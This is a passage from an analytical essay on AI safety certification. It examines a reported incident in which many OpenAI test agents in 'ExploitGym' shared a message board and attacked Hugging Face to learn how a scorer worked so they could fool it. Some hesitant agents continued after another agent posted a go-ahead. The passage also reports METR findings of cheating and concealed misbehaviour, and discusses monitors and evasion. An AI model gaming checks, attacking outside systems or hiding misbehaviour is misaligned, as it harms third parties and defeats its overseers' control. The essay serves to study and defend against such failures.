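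Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI considers the agents' attempts to find solutions online to be a main cause of the incident, but METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

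METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse very long transcripts, and did not examine the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says all important removals were mentioned.

### Tests that bore on the incident

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In cybersecurity, the category most relevant to the attack, it rates GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical, and reports that the model couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. The incident doesn't prove this rating wrong, because a different model carried out most of the attack and hundreds of agents shared what they found. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. A rating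 of what one agent can do may therefore understate what many can do together.

Tests of propensity also gave some warning. OpenAI reported in the same system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions that users had not requested, although it rarely did. In an evaluation published on 26 June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. But METR focused on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

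A certifier who checked these results separately could have found each one tolerable. The model was strong at hacking but not Critical, and it only occasionally exceeded its instructions. The danger arose when a very large number of copies of a model with both traits worked on impossible tasks and had a way to communicate.

A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when many agents are running. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 1 agent in 10,000 started a message board, 20,000 agents would start two on average, and the other agents could then join them. Agents also changed one another's behaviour. Some refused to take part, but OpenAI describes one that recognised it should not harm outside systems and still continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Testing agents in isolation would have shown this agent's hesitation, but not how easily another agent persuaded it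 to continue.

Most other category tests had little bearing on the incident, since results for self-harm, hate or biological weapons are almost no help in predicting whether agents will attack outside systems to pass a test. OpenAI had no specific test for that tendency during ExploitGym and created one only afterwards. A chatbot benchmark such as AILuminate wouldn't have covered the tendency either, because it examines only written answers.

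A certificate for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been correct and still not have prevented the incident, because it would not have covered an unreleased research model or Sol with its safeguards reduced. In OpenAI's later tests, a model's tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products.

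OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires cyber safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High-rated model, but during these tests OpenAI did not run the monitors it already used on most of its internal coding agents. A limit on cyber risk offers little protection if the company exempts the tests that measure that risk.

The division between safety and security may also have slowed the response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In late May, an internal team had noticed the use of a message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, those leading the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Cyber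 tests resumed on 7 July.

### Testing combinations

A certifier could test hazards in combination. Twelve categories make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. With 1,000 prompts for each combination, the certifier would need 66,000 prompts for the pairs and another 220,000 for the groups of three.

Testing pairs of conditions could still find many problems. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied software failures that led to medical device recalls. One condition or a pair of conditions was enough to trigger about 97% of the failures that were described in enough detail. AI systems may be different, because users can write an unlimited variety of requests and agents can influence one another. The Hugging Face incident involved at least five conditions: hacking ability, a willingness to break rules, impossible tasks, a shared means of communication and missing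 safeguards.

Testers would therefore have to choose combinations by working out how serious harm could happen. After the incident, OpenAI created a test for one such combination. It gives a capable model a difficult hacking task and measures whether the model attacks systems outside that task. The test would have been more useful before July, but someone would have had to think of it by then.

### Holding back part of each limit

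A certifier could also lower each limit to allow for combined risks, as the EU's proposed factor for chemical mixtures would. Dividing each 1% limit by 12 would keep the chance of at least one serious event from the 12 hazards at or below 1%, whether or not the hazards were independent. This solves the accumulation problem for one system, but it has the same drawback as tightening every limit for the hospital robot.

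A reserve helps less with combinations. In the fraud example, limits of 50% instead of 60% would still allow model X. Limits of 20% would keep the chance of completing the fraud to 4%, but only if the certifier had correctly assumed that the fraud took both abilities. A harm that fits no category has no limit that the certifier could tighten.

It is also unclear how a certifier would hold back part of a capability threshold, because a rating of High can't be divided by 12 the way a violation rate can. The certifier could instead require the safeguards for Critical once a model was close to that level. This might have led to stricter controls on ExploitGym, but only if the rule also applied to unreleased models during tests.

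### A safety case for the whole system

A safety case can cover interactions because it must justify a claim about the whole system in its actual surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for AI at present, so they recommend placing an AI component inside several layers of simpler, better-understood safeguards.

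They also recommend methods of hazard analysis that include people and organisations. One such method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, helped researchers find previously unrecognised hazards in two AI systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for criminal justice. This is evidence that a systematic search can find hazards missing from an existing list, but not that it finds all of them.

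Anyone writing a safety case for ExploitGym would have had to explain why agents could not affect anything outside the test. They might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared a software service. But they could also have wrongly concluded that the agents were contained, because OpenAI had tested its isolation measures and the agents got through by using flaws that nobody knew about. A case that relied on isolation alone would have failed when the isolation did. Also requiring independent monitoring and a way to stop the test quickly would have made the case stronger, and OpenAI has since committed to overlapping controls of this kind.

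### Monitoring

Unlike tests, monitoring can detect a problem before anyone has a category for it. OpenAI eventually discovered the agents' activity through an alert about unusual use of login credentials. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the company also looks for unsafe patterns across conversations that would not be clear from any single moment. This could catch some of the cumulative harms that AILuminate leaves out.

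OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company improved that system after studying what the agents had done, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A certifier could require a rule like this and check whether staff follow it.

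In its June evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring is also poorly suited to irreversible harms, such as those from a biological weapon.

### The same gaps in a single benchmark score

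A single benchmark score does not close these gaps, although they are sometimes a reason to prefer an overall judgement. An average does not show how risks accumulate. If each of 12 independent hazards has a 1% chance of causing a serious event, the average is 1%, but the chance of at least one event is 11.4%. A total like the one nuclear analysts use would include this accumulation, but it requires a separate estimate for every hazard in a common unit. Both the total and the average omit any hazard that nobody has listed.

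A score can also obscure both ability and misbehaviour by mixing them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A certifier who used the 11-hour figure would have rated the model as less capable because it cheated.
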